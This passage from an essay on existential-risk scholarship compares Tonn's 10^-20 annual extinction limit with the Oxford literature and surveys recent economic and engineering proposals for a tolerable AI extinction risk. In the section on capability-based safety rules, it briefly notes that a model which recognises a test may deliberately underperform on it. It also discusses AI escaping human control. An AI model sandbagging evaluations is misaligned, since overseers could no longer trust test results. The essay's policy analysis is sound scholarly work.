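Other people did notice Tonn's work. In an article for the 2015 issue, Baum listed Tonn's 1999 paper alongside works by Carl Sagan, Derek Parfit, Bostrom and Matheny that argue for preventing catastrophe for the sake of the far future. A Harvard reading list from the same year included Tonn and Stiefel and an article from the 2009 special issue, though not under AI. References to the limit itself are harder to find, but the paper that proposed it appears in *All publications*, a bibliography from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

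The evidence that Tonn read the Oxford writers is stronger than the evidence that they read his work. In 2018 he cited Bostrom, Matheny and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, along with his own 2009 paper on acceptable risk.

Publishing in different journals may have kept the groups apart at first. Bostrom's main papers appeared in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, *Utilitas* and *Global Policy*, while most of Tonn's appeared in *Futures*. This explanation is much weaker after 2015, because by then researchers who worried about AI were writing for futures journals themselves. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk produced its own special issue of *Futures*, with fifteen papers. The journal *Foresight* ran another on existential risk, with contributors including Yampolskiy and the Oxford researchers Anders Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong.

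### Did the futurists study the wrong dangers?

The abstracts in the 2009 special issue did not mention AI, and most of its scenarios involved climate change, war or falling populations. Bostrom had a stated reason to pass over such work. He worried that new research money would go to relatively minor risks that established disciplines could study with familiar methods. He counted machine superintelligence, advanced nanotechnology and future synthetic biology among the far more important areas. He would probably have put several of the special issue's articles in the less important group, though this is an inference, and it is less certain for the issue as a whole.

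The dangers the futurists described were also slow. Beard and Torres describe the lawyer and researcher Karin Kuhlemann's distinction between "sexy" and "unsexy" risks. Sexy risks, such as asteroid impacts and AI, strike suddenly and belong to a recognisable discipline. Unsexy risks, such as soil erosion and overpopulation, build up gradually and fall between disciplines. Kuhlemann thinks scholars have neglected the unsexy kind. She campaigns on population, so she has her own reasons for wanting these risks to get more attention, but her distinction fits the special issue well, since one of its dangers was extinction through a thousand years of low birth rates.

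AI is missing from one of Tonn's recent publications too. In an August 2025 essay for physicians, Tonn and Tonn name nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and biological terrorism as existential risks. They say the full list is long, so they may not think AI is harmless. But the only risk they discuss at length is falling fertility, for which they cite Bainbridge's article from the special issue. They write that humanity would then end in what Bostrom called a "whimper", though Bostrom used the word differently. Their recommendations are for doctors and futurists, such as looking for room in medical ethics courses to teach about human extinction.

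The choice of topics better explains why AI safety researchers neglected the scenarios than why they neglected the limit. An annual limit of 10^-20 covers extinction from any cause, so someone who cared only about AI could have used it without reading about birth rates.

### A limit with no next step

Donors and researchers could not use Tonn's limit to decide what to do first, because the published estimates of extinction risk were already far above it in 2009.

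Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good with limited time and money, was mainly concerned with choosing what to do first. According to Beard and Torres, its members compare problems by how important, neglected and tractable they are. Many of those who focused on the far future chose AI because they expected their resources to achieve the most there, whether or not they thought it was the most likely cause of catastrophe.

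For example, suppose that nuclear war is ten times as likely as AI to cause extinction, that the world spends $1 billion a year on preventing nuclear war and $10 million on AI safety, and that doubling the spending on either problem removes the same share of its risk. An extra $10 million would double the spending on AI safety but raise the spending on preventing nuclear war by only 1%, so it would reduce the total risk of extinction about seven times as much if it went to AI safety. Both risks exceed Tonn's limit, so the limit doesn't help a donor choose between them.

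Tonn later recognized this problem himself. In their 2014 paper, Tonn and Stiefel noted how little research addressed what society should do once the risk exceeds the acceptable threshold. A year later, Baum and Tonn complained that most of the literature was about the moral significance of catastrophes, the difficulty of estimating their probability, and the nature and size of the threats. They wrote that "ultimately people need to know what to do". That criticism applies to Tonn's 2009 paper as much as to the work from Oxford.

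The statement that the risk must stay below 10^-20 also gave researchers no comparable problem to work on. In 2002, by contrast, Bostrom drew on ideas from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky to describe a superintelligence that is given a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a computer to solve it, killing the person who asked. A computer scientist can try to work out how to give a machine goals that do not lead to this.

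A limit on extinction risk is most useful when a specific project needs approval, as the Brookhaven collider did. In 2009 there was no comparable proposal to build a superintelligence. This may be why such limits have attracted more interest now that companies are building very capable AI systems.

The Oxford writers did not reject the idea of a very low total risk. According to Cremer and Kemp, Toby Ord wants humanity to reduce existential risk to a minimum, a state he calls "existential security", and then spend a long time considering what future it wants. This resembles Tonn's standard, which is a limit that people must meet before they proceed, but Ord treats low risk as a goal to work towards.

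### Money and readers

Bostrom also had his own organisation, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which he founded in 2005 and ran until the university closed it in 2024. The institute maintained a public website on existential risk with papers and a reading list. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson started the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2006, and Beard and Torres link such blogs closely to the effective altruism movement. Tonn had a university post and a career in energy and public policy, but a much smaller audience.

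Funding for work on these risks came later. By Cremer and Kemp's count, Open Philanthropy, a funder backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, had given $196 million to work on potential risks from AI, $99 million to biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and $37 million to projects on global catastrophic risks by December 2021. AI received about 59% of the total for these three areas, though some of that money went to work on lesser dangers than extinction. The Future of Humanity Institute alone had received over $14 million.

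These grants cannot explain why Tonn's paper attracted so little attention at first. Bostrom left it off his list in 2013, before the Future of Life Institute was founded in 2014 or the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2016. But the money probably prolonged the neglect, because many people entered the field through organisations that already used Bostrom's definitions and expected-value reasoning.

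Beard and Torres suggest that some scholars may have held back criticism of effective altruism for fear of losing resources, though they admit this is hard to verify. Such fear would explain little about Tonn, who was already working on these questions before the movement existed.

### Different views of technology

Cremer and Kemp call the dominant school the "techno-utopian approach". They say it combines three beliefs: that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits (transhumanism), that a larger total of wellbeing is always better, and that effects on the far future should often decide what people do now. They argue that its followers see technological progress as necessary and almost impossible to stop, and so rarely consider banning a dangerous technology. Cremer and Kemp think bans can work. Among their examples is a 1976 treaty against altering the environment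 as a weapon, which seems to have curtailed military research into weather control.

A rule that would forbid most technology is of little use to people who believe that technology cannot be stopped, and those who believe that a permanent halt would be an existential disaster have reason to oppose it.

The two sides also seem to disagree about human nature. Tonn and Tonn write that one of our duties to future generations is to protect the essential nature of being human. Bostrom wrote that permanently ruling out any transformation of human biology might itself be an existential catastrophe. These positions are compatible only if the essential part of being human is something other than biology.

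However, Cremer and Kemp want to replace the approach they describe, and they make it sound more uniform than it is. Bostrom accepted that countries might have to cooperate to give up dangerous lines of research. Tonn wanted humans to carry Earth's life beyond the planet, which would require a great deal of technology.

Bostrom's 2013 paper also contains ideas very similar to two of Tonn's three duties. He quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who in 1989 described the future of humanity as "a vast project" to which people owe some loyalty. This is close to the Unfinished Business Criterion. In a section called "Keeping our options alive", Bostrom argues that people may be confused about what is valuable and should preserve their ability to find out, which is close to the Maintaining Options Criterion. But Bostrom concludes that humanity should look for a safe path to advanced technology,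 while Tonn concluded that the risk must stay below a fixed number. AI researchers who read Bostrom therefore encountered much of Tonn's moral reasoning but not his numerical limit on risk.

Critics of the Oxford approach had their own reasons not to adopt Tonn's figure. Cremer and Kemp think citizens should deliberate and decide together which risks are worth taking. A limit that one scholar derived from three duties does not meet that standard, even if the duties are less controversial than transhumanism.

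### Why Matheny and not Tonn?

Matheny's 2007 paper partly tests these explanations. Like Tonn, Matheny was not a philosopher, and he wrote about asteroids instead of AI. His paper appeared in *Risk Analysis*, where Kent had published in 2004 and Tonn and Stiefel would publish in 2013. Yet Bostrom included it among his four examples and cited it again when arguing that even a small probability of catastrophe could matter a great deal. Covering an unfashionable danger in an unfamiliar journal was therefore not enough to keep a paper out of the Oxford literature.

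Matheny's method was much closer to Bostrom's than Tonn's was. A donor can use a cost of $2.50 per life-year to compare asteroid defence with medicine, but cannot do this with a limit on acceptable risk. Matheny also had personal connections to the Oxford researchers. In 2008 Matheny wrote an article with Sandberg and Ćirković on reducing the risk of human extinction, and Bostrom thanked Matheny for comments on the 2013 paper. Either the method or the connections could explain why Bostrom cited Matheny and not Tonn.

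By 2015 Tonn had connections to people who worked on AI, because he was editing their articles, but the limit still did not catch on. This suggests that the method mattered more than connections did. The evidence is not strong, because expected-value reasoning was well established by then and even a more practical alternative might have come too late.

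## How is a tolerable extinction risk from AI argued for now?

In September 2026, millions of people learned that leading AI researchers put the risk of catastrophe from AI at 10%, 20% or higher. A resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The researchers' figures are guesses at how likely a catastrophe is. A few economists, philosophers and computer scientists have asked how high the risk may be before people should refuse to build the technology. Their answers run from 97% down to one in a billion a year.

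### Trading growth for survival

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones weighs the consumption AI might add against the chance that it kills everyone. In his simplest model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a fixed risk of extinction. To compare the two, he values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year.

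If the extinction risk is 1% a year, the expected loss is 1% of six years' consumption, or 6%. The gain is 10%, so people should use the AI. If the risk is 2%, the loss is 12% and they should shut it down at once. The highest tolerable annual risk is therefore

growth rate ÷ value of a year of life = 10% ÷ 6 ≈ 1.7%

This limit tightens as people get richer, because extra money matters less to them and extra years of life matter more. How quickly it tightens depends on what economists call risk aversion. If every doubling of consumption is equally welcome (logarithmic utility), people facing a 1% annual risk should use the AI for 40 years, by which time they would be 55 times richer and would have run a total extinction risk of 33%. With a risk aversion of 2, there is a limit to how good life can get, however rich people are, so they should stop after four and a half years, when they would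 be 57% richer and would have run a total risk of 4%.

Jones also considered a risk that people run only once, when they launch the AI. They should accept a risk of up to 4.9% if their risk aversion is 2, and up to 1.9% if it is 3. Even if the AI made everyone infinitely rich overnight, these limits would rise only to 7.1% and 2.6%, because of the ceiling. They would rise far more, to 29% and 26.5%, if the AI also brought medical progress that halved the death rate, so that people lived for 200 years on average instead of 100.

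Jones called his annual risks of 1% and 2% "completely made up", and his aim was more to show what the answer depends on than to give one. He also treated a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. HSE's limits on individual risk have the same weakness, because they don't distinguish a shared danger from many separate ones. Jones acknowledged that many people would want a stricter limit for extinction. Growiec and Prettner (2025) give one reason for it in *The Paradox of Doom*: families can make up for individual deaths, but not for extinction, by having children.

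### A stricter planner

The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner have also calculated a tolerable risk. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, imagine a benevolent planner who chooses for all of humanity and tries to maximise

∫ e^(−ρt) × u(C(t)) × M(t) dt

This is a sum over all future time. C(t) is consumption at time t, u is the wellbeing it brings, and M(t) is the probability that humanity has survived until then. The discount rate, ρ, makes later years count for less.

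Without an AI takeover, the economy grows by 1.75% a year. With one, it might grow by 30%, because human decisions would no longer slow it down. But if the AI's goals conflict with human wellbeing, everyone dies immediately. Call the probability of this p, the total wellbeing without a takeover W₀, and the total if all goes well W₁. The planner should go ahead if (1 − p) × W₁ is greater than W₀, so the highest tolerable risk is

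p = 1 − W₀ ÷ W₁

With a discount rate of 3% and a risk aversion of 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, p is 0.28%. With logarithmic utility it is 45%, and with a risk aversion of 2 it is about 0.001%. Thus p varies by a factor of about 40,000 within a range of risk aversion that they describe as reasonable.

They also calculated limits for a risk that continues every year after the takeover. These are about one in 11,000 a year with a risk aversion of 1.5, and one in 2.8 million with a risk aversion of 2.

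The figure of 0.28% is surprisingly far below Jones's limits, given that AI brings three times as much growth in this model. The choice of units seems to explain the difference. The published results fit the formula only if people today consume about 47,000 times the minimum, the level at which being alive is no better than being dead. This is roughly the ratio one would get by measuring consumption in dollars and setting the minimum at one dollar a year. With a risk aversion of 1.5, people that far above the minimum already have 99.5% of the highest possible wellbeing, so growth can add almost nothing. A year of life is then worth about 430 years' consumption, compared with six for Jones.

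If a year of life is worth six years of consumption and nothing else changes, the tolerable risk rises from 0.28% to about 16%. The lower figure is therefore weak evidence about what a benevolent planner should accept.

Their other main conclusion, that the world spends far too little on AI safety, is more robust. With logarithmic utility, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. Using Jones's value for a year of life lowers this only to about 80%. By comparison, the world spent around $50 million to reduce catastrophic risks from AI in 2020.

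The discount rate matters to anyone who believes in duties to future generations. With a risk aversion of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3% a year, the planner would accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after the takeover, because everything after that date makes up only about 0.28% of the value of the future. Accepting this would violate all three of Tonn's obligations.

### Counting only people alive today

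Nick Bostrom built his earlier argument on the enormous number of people who might live in the future. In a recent working paper he leaves them out. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, supposes that people alive now have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing, and everyone had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Let x be the risk that launching it kills everyone. Launching it now gives people more years of life on average than never doing so if

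(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, takes a very different view, warning that technology companies are gambling with humanity's future (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*). Bostrom rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. He prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease considering a dangerous operation, since everyone alive will die without one.

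The 97% figure compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it, but waiting may be better than either. Suppose the risk is 80% today but would fall to 40% after ten years of safety research. If one in 40 people died each year, about 22% would die during the wait, but each person's chance of living to benefit would still rise from 20% to about 47%. In Bostrom's later models, which include such delays, the best option for many inputs is to move quickly until the technology is nearly ready and then pause briefly, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

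Bostrom does not claim that this covers all of ethics, and he leaves the interests of future generations for later work. But the comparison with surgery has a problem even for people alive now, because a patient agrees to the operation. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who could save five minutes by jumping an opening drawbridge, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, and who at least asks the passengers first. Häggström accepts that giving every person on Earth a veto would stop almost any large project, and thinks AI companies need democratic consent instead, from voters who understand the risk. Growiec and Prettner point out that the decision will probably fall to a few company heads and politicians, who may mind the risk much less than most people do.

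Häggström also discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who said in 2023 that he would accept a 2% risk of extinction from AI. Aaronson thinks humanity faces many other dangers and hopes AI will help with them. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. He gives no exact limit of his own, but says it is far above 10^-30 and far below the current risk, which he puts at 10% or more.

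### Limits borrowed from engineering

Russell's own limit is much stricter. He thought the risk from AI should be no worse than the background risk from asteroids and similar dangers, and he did not derive this limit from AI's benefits. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes him as saying that the range people would accept as reasonable is "closer to 1 in 100 million per year". He was giving pre-trial testimony on 2 December 2025 for Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Kent put the asteroid risk at between 10^-9 and 10^-8 a year, so Russell's limit is at the top of that range. It also resembles the "asteroid test" that physicists discussed for colliders, and Kent's objection to that test applies here too.

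Russell explained the figure differently in an interview that month, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks (2025)*. He argued that if people accept a one in ten million chance of a nuclear meltdown each year, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concluded that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous". This multiple is correct if the present risk is about 0.1% a year, or 10% over a century. The interview also attributes estimates of 10% to 25% to company heads, but gives no time span for them. If those estimates covered a single decade, the systems would be roughly ten times further over the limit.

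Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, uses the atomic bomb as a precedent. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (10 May 2025) reported that Tegmark and three of his students want companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. Tegmark's own estimate was 90%. He hopes that if several companies agreed on a figure, governments would find the political will for global safety rules.

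Tegmark's proposed Compton constant is an estimate of the risk of losing control of an AI, and it sets no limit on that risk. In Pearl Buck's account, Compton had both an estimate and a level above which he would stop. Losing control of an AI also differs from extinction, since people might survive it. Compton's figure is an awkward model for a rigorous calculation, because nobody has found a calculation behind it.

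Other writers use engineering methods without proposing a number. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) divide the route to extinction into steps, such as a failure that spreads, a failure to stop it and a failure to recover. They argue that each step needs separate evidence, which is much like asking how likely each block of a futurist's scenario is. They do not think anyone can yet estimate the probability of the whole route.

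### What the rules measure

Governments have started to regulate the most dangerous AI systems. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) list three measures that address loss of control: California's Senate Bill 53, the AI Risk Evaluation Act that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the US Congress, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

The California law defines a catastrophe by its size, for example an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, but sets no maximum acceptable probability. HSE's rule for industrial sites also starts at 50 deaths, but sets the maximum at one in 5,000 a year. The European code has each developer define its own risk tiers by what a model can do and justify which tiers it will accept.

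Companies take a similar approach in their safety frameworks. Häggström describes the first version of OpenAI's framework, from 2023. The company tested each model's abilities in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and autonomy. It rated the risk in each area from "Low" to "Critical" and took the highest rating as the model's overall risk. This rating determined whether OpenAI could release the model. Häggström notes that Anthropic and Google have similar frameworks.

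A limit on capabilities is easier to check than a limit on extinction risk, because testers can give a model a task and see whether it succeeds. But a model can pass every test and still be too dangerous. If testers have a one in 1,000 chance of missing a dangerous ability, and a missed ability has a one in 1,000 chance of leading to extinction within a year, the risk is one in a million, or 100 times Russell's looser limit. Häggström thinks testers could easily miss something. They cannot try every situation a model will encounter, and a model that recognises a test may deliberately do badly on it.

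### Why the limits are so far apart

The table compares the proposed limits with Kent's and Tonn's. A risk taken only once, at the launch, has no annual equivalent. Tonn's figure is in the annual column on the assumption that he meant a yearly rate.

| Source | One-off limit | Annual limit | Do benefits count? | Whose lives count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, now or never | 97% | – | Yes | People alive now |
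| Jones, AI halves the death rate | 29% | – | Yes | Everyone, later years discounted |
| Jones, growth only | 4.9% | 1.7% | Yes | Everyone, later years discounted |
| Aaronson | 2% | – | Yes | Not stated |
| Growiec and Prettner, risk aversion 1.5 | 0.28% | 9 × 10^-5 | Yes | Everyone, later years discounted |
| Growiec and Prettner, risk aversion 2 | 0.001% | 4 × 10^-7 | Yes | Everyone, later years discounted |
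| Russell | – | 10^-9 to 10^-8 | No | Not stated |
| Kent, present population | – | 10^-15 | No | People alive now |
| Tonn | – | 10^-20 or less | No | Future generations |
| Kent, all future people | – | 10^-22 | No | Everyone, equally |

Neither *The A.I. Dilemma* nor *The Economics of p(doom)* cites Tonn or Kent, though both cite Bostrom and Toby Ord. Russell started from reactors and asteroids, and Tegmark from Compton. Recent writers have therefore returned to the question of how much extinction risk is acceptable largely without using the earlier answers.

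Anyone who leaves out the benefits needs another starting point, usually a risk that people already accept. Russell and Kent both started from nuclear safety. Russell made the extinction limit 10 to 100 times stricter than the meltdown limit, while Kent kept expected deaths the same for both. If a meltdown killed 10,000 people, Kent's method would turn Russell's meltdown limit of one in ten million a year into an extinction limit of about 10^-13 a year for a world of eight billion. Russell's extinction limits allow between eight and 80 expected deaths a year, which would match the meltdown limit only if a meltdown killed at least 80 million people.

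The economists' limits depend heavily on how much future people count. In Jones's model with a risk aversion of 2, people today already have six-sevenths of the highest possible wellbeing, and ordinary growth of 2% a year slowly closes the gap. Making everyone infinitely rich at once would therefore only bring forward something that is coming anyway. Added up over all future time, the gain is worth about seven years of life at its best. If humanity would otherwise last a billion years, and every year counts equally, the highest tolerable risk is

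7 years ÷ 1,000,000,000 years = 7 × 10^-9

instead of the 7.1% that Jones found with discounting. Bostrom made the same point in 2003, when he argued that safety matters far more than speed. The result is close to Russell's limits, although it counts the benefits and his do not. It is still 700 billion times Tonn's.

But Jones found that if AI also halves the death rate, caring more about the future can raise the tolerable risk above 90%, because every later generation would live twice as long. This assumes that nobody would ever find the same treatments without AI. If researchers would find them a century later anyway, launching the AI now gains only a century of longer lives. Weighed against a billion years of humanity's future, that gain justifies a risk of at most about one in ten million.
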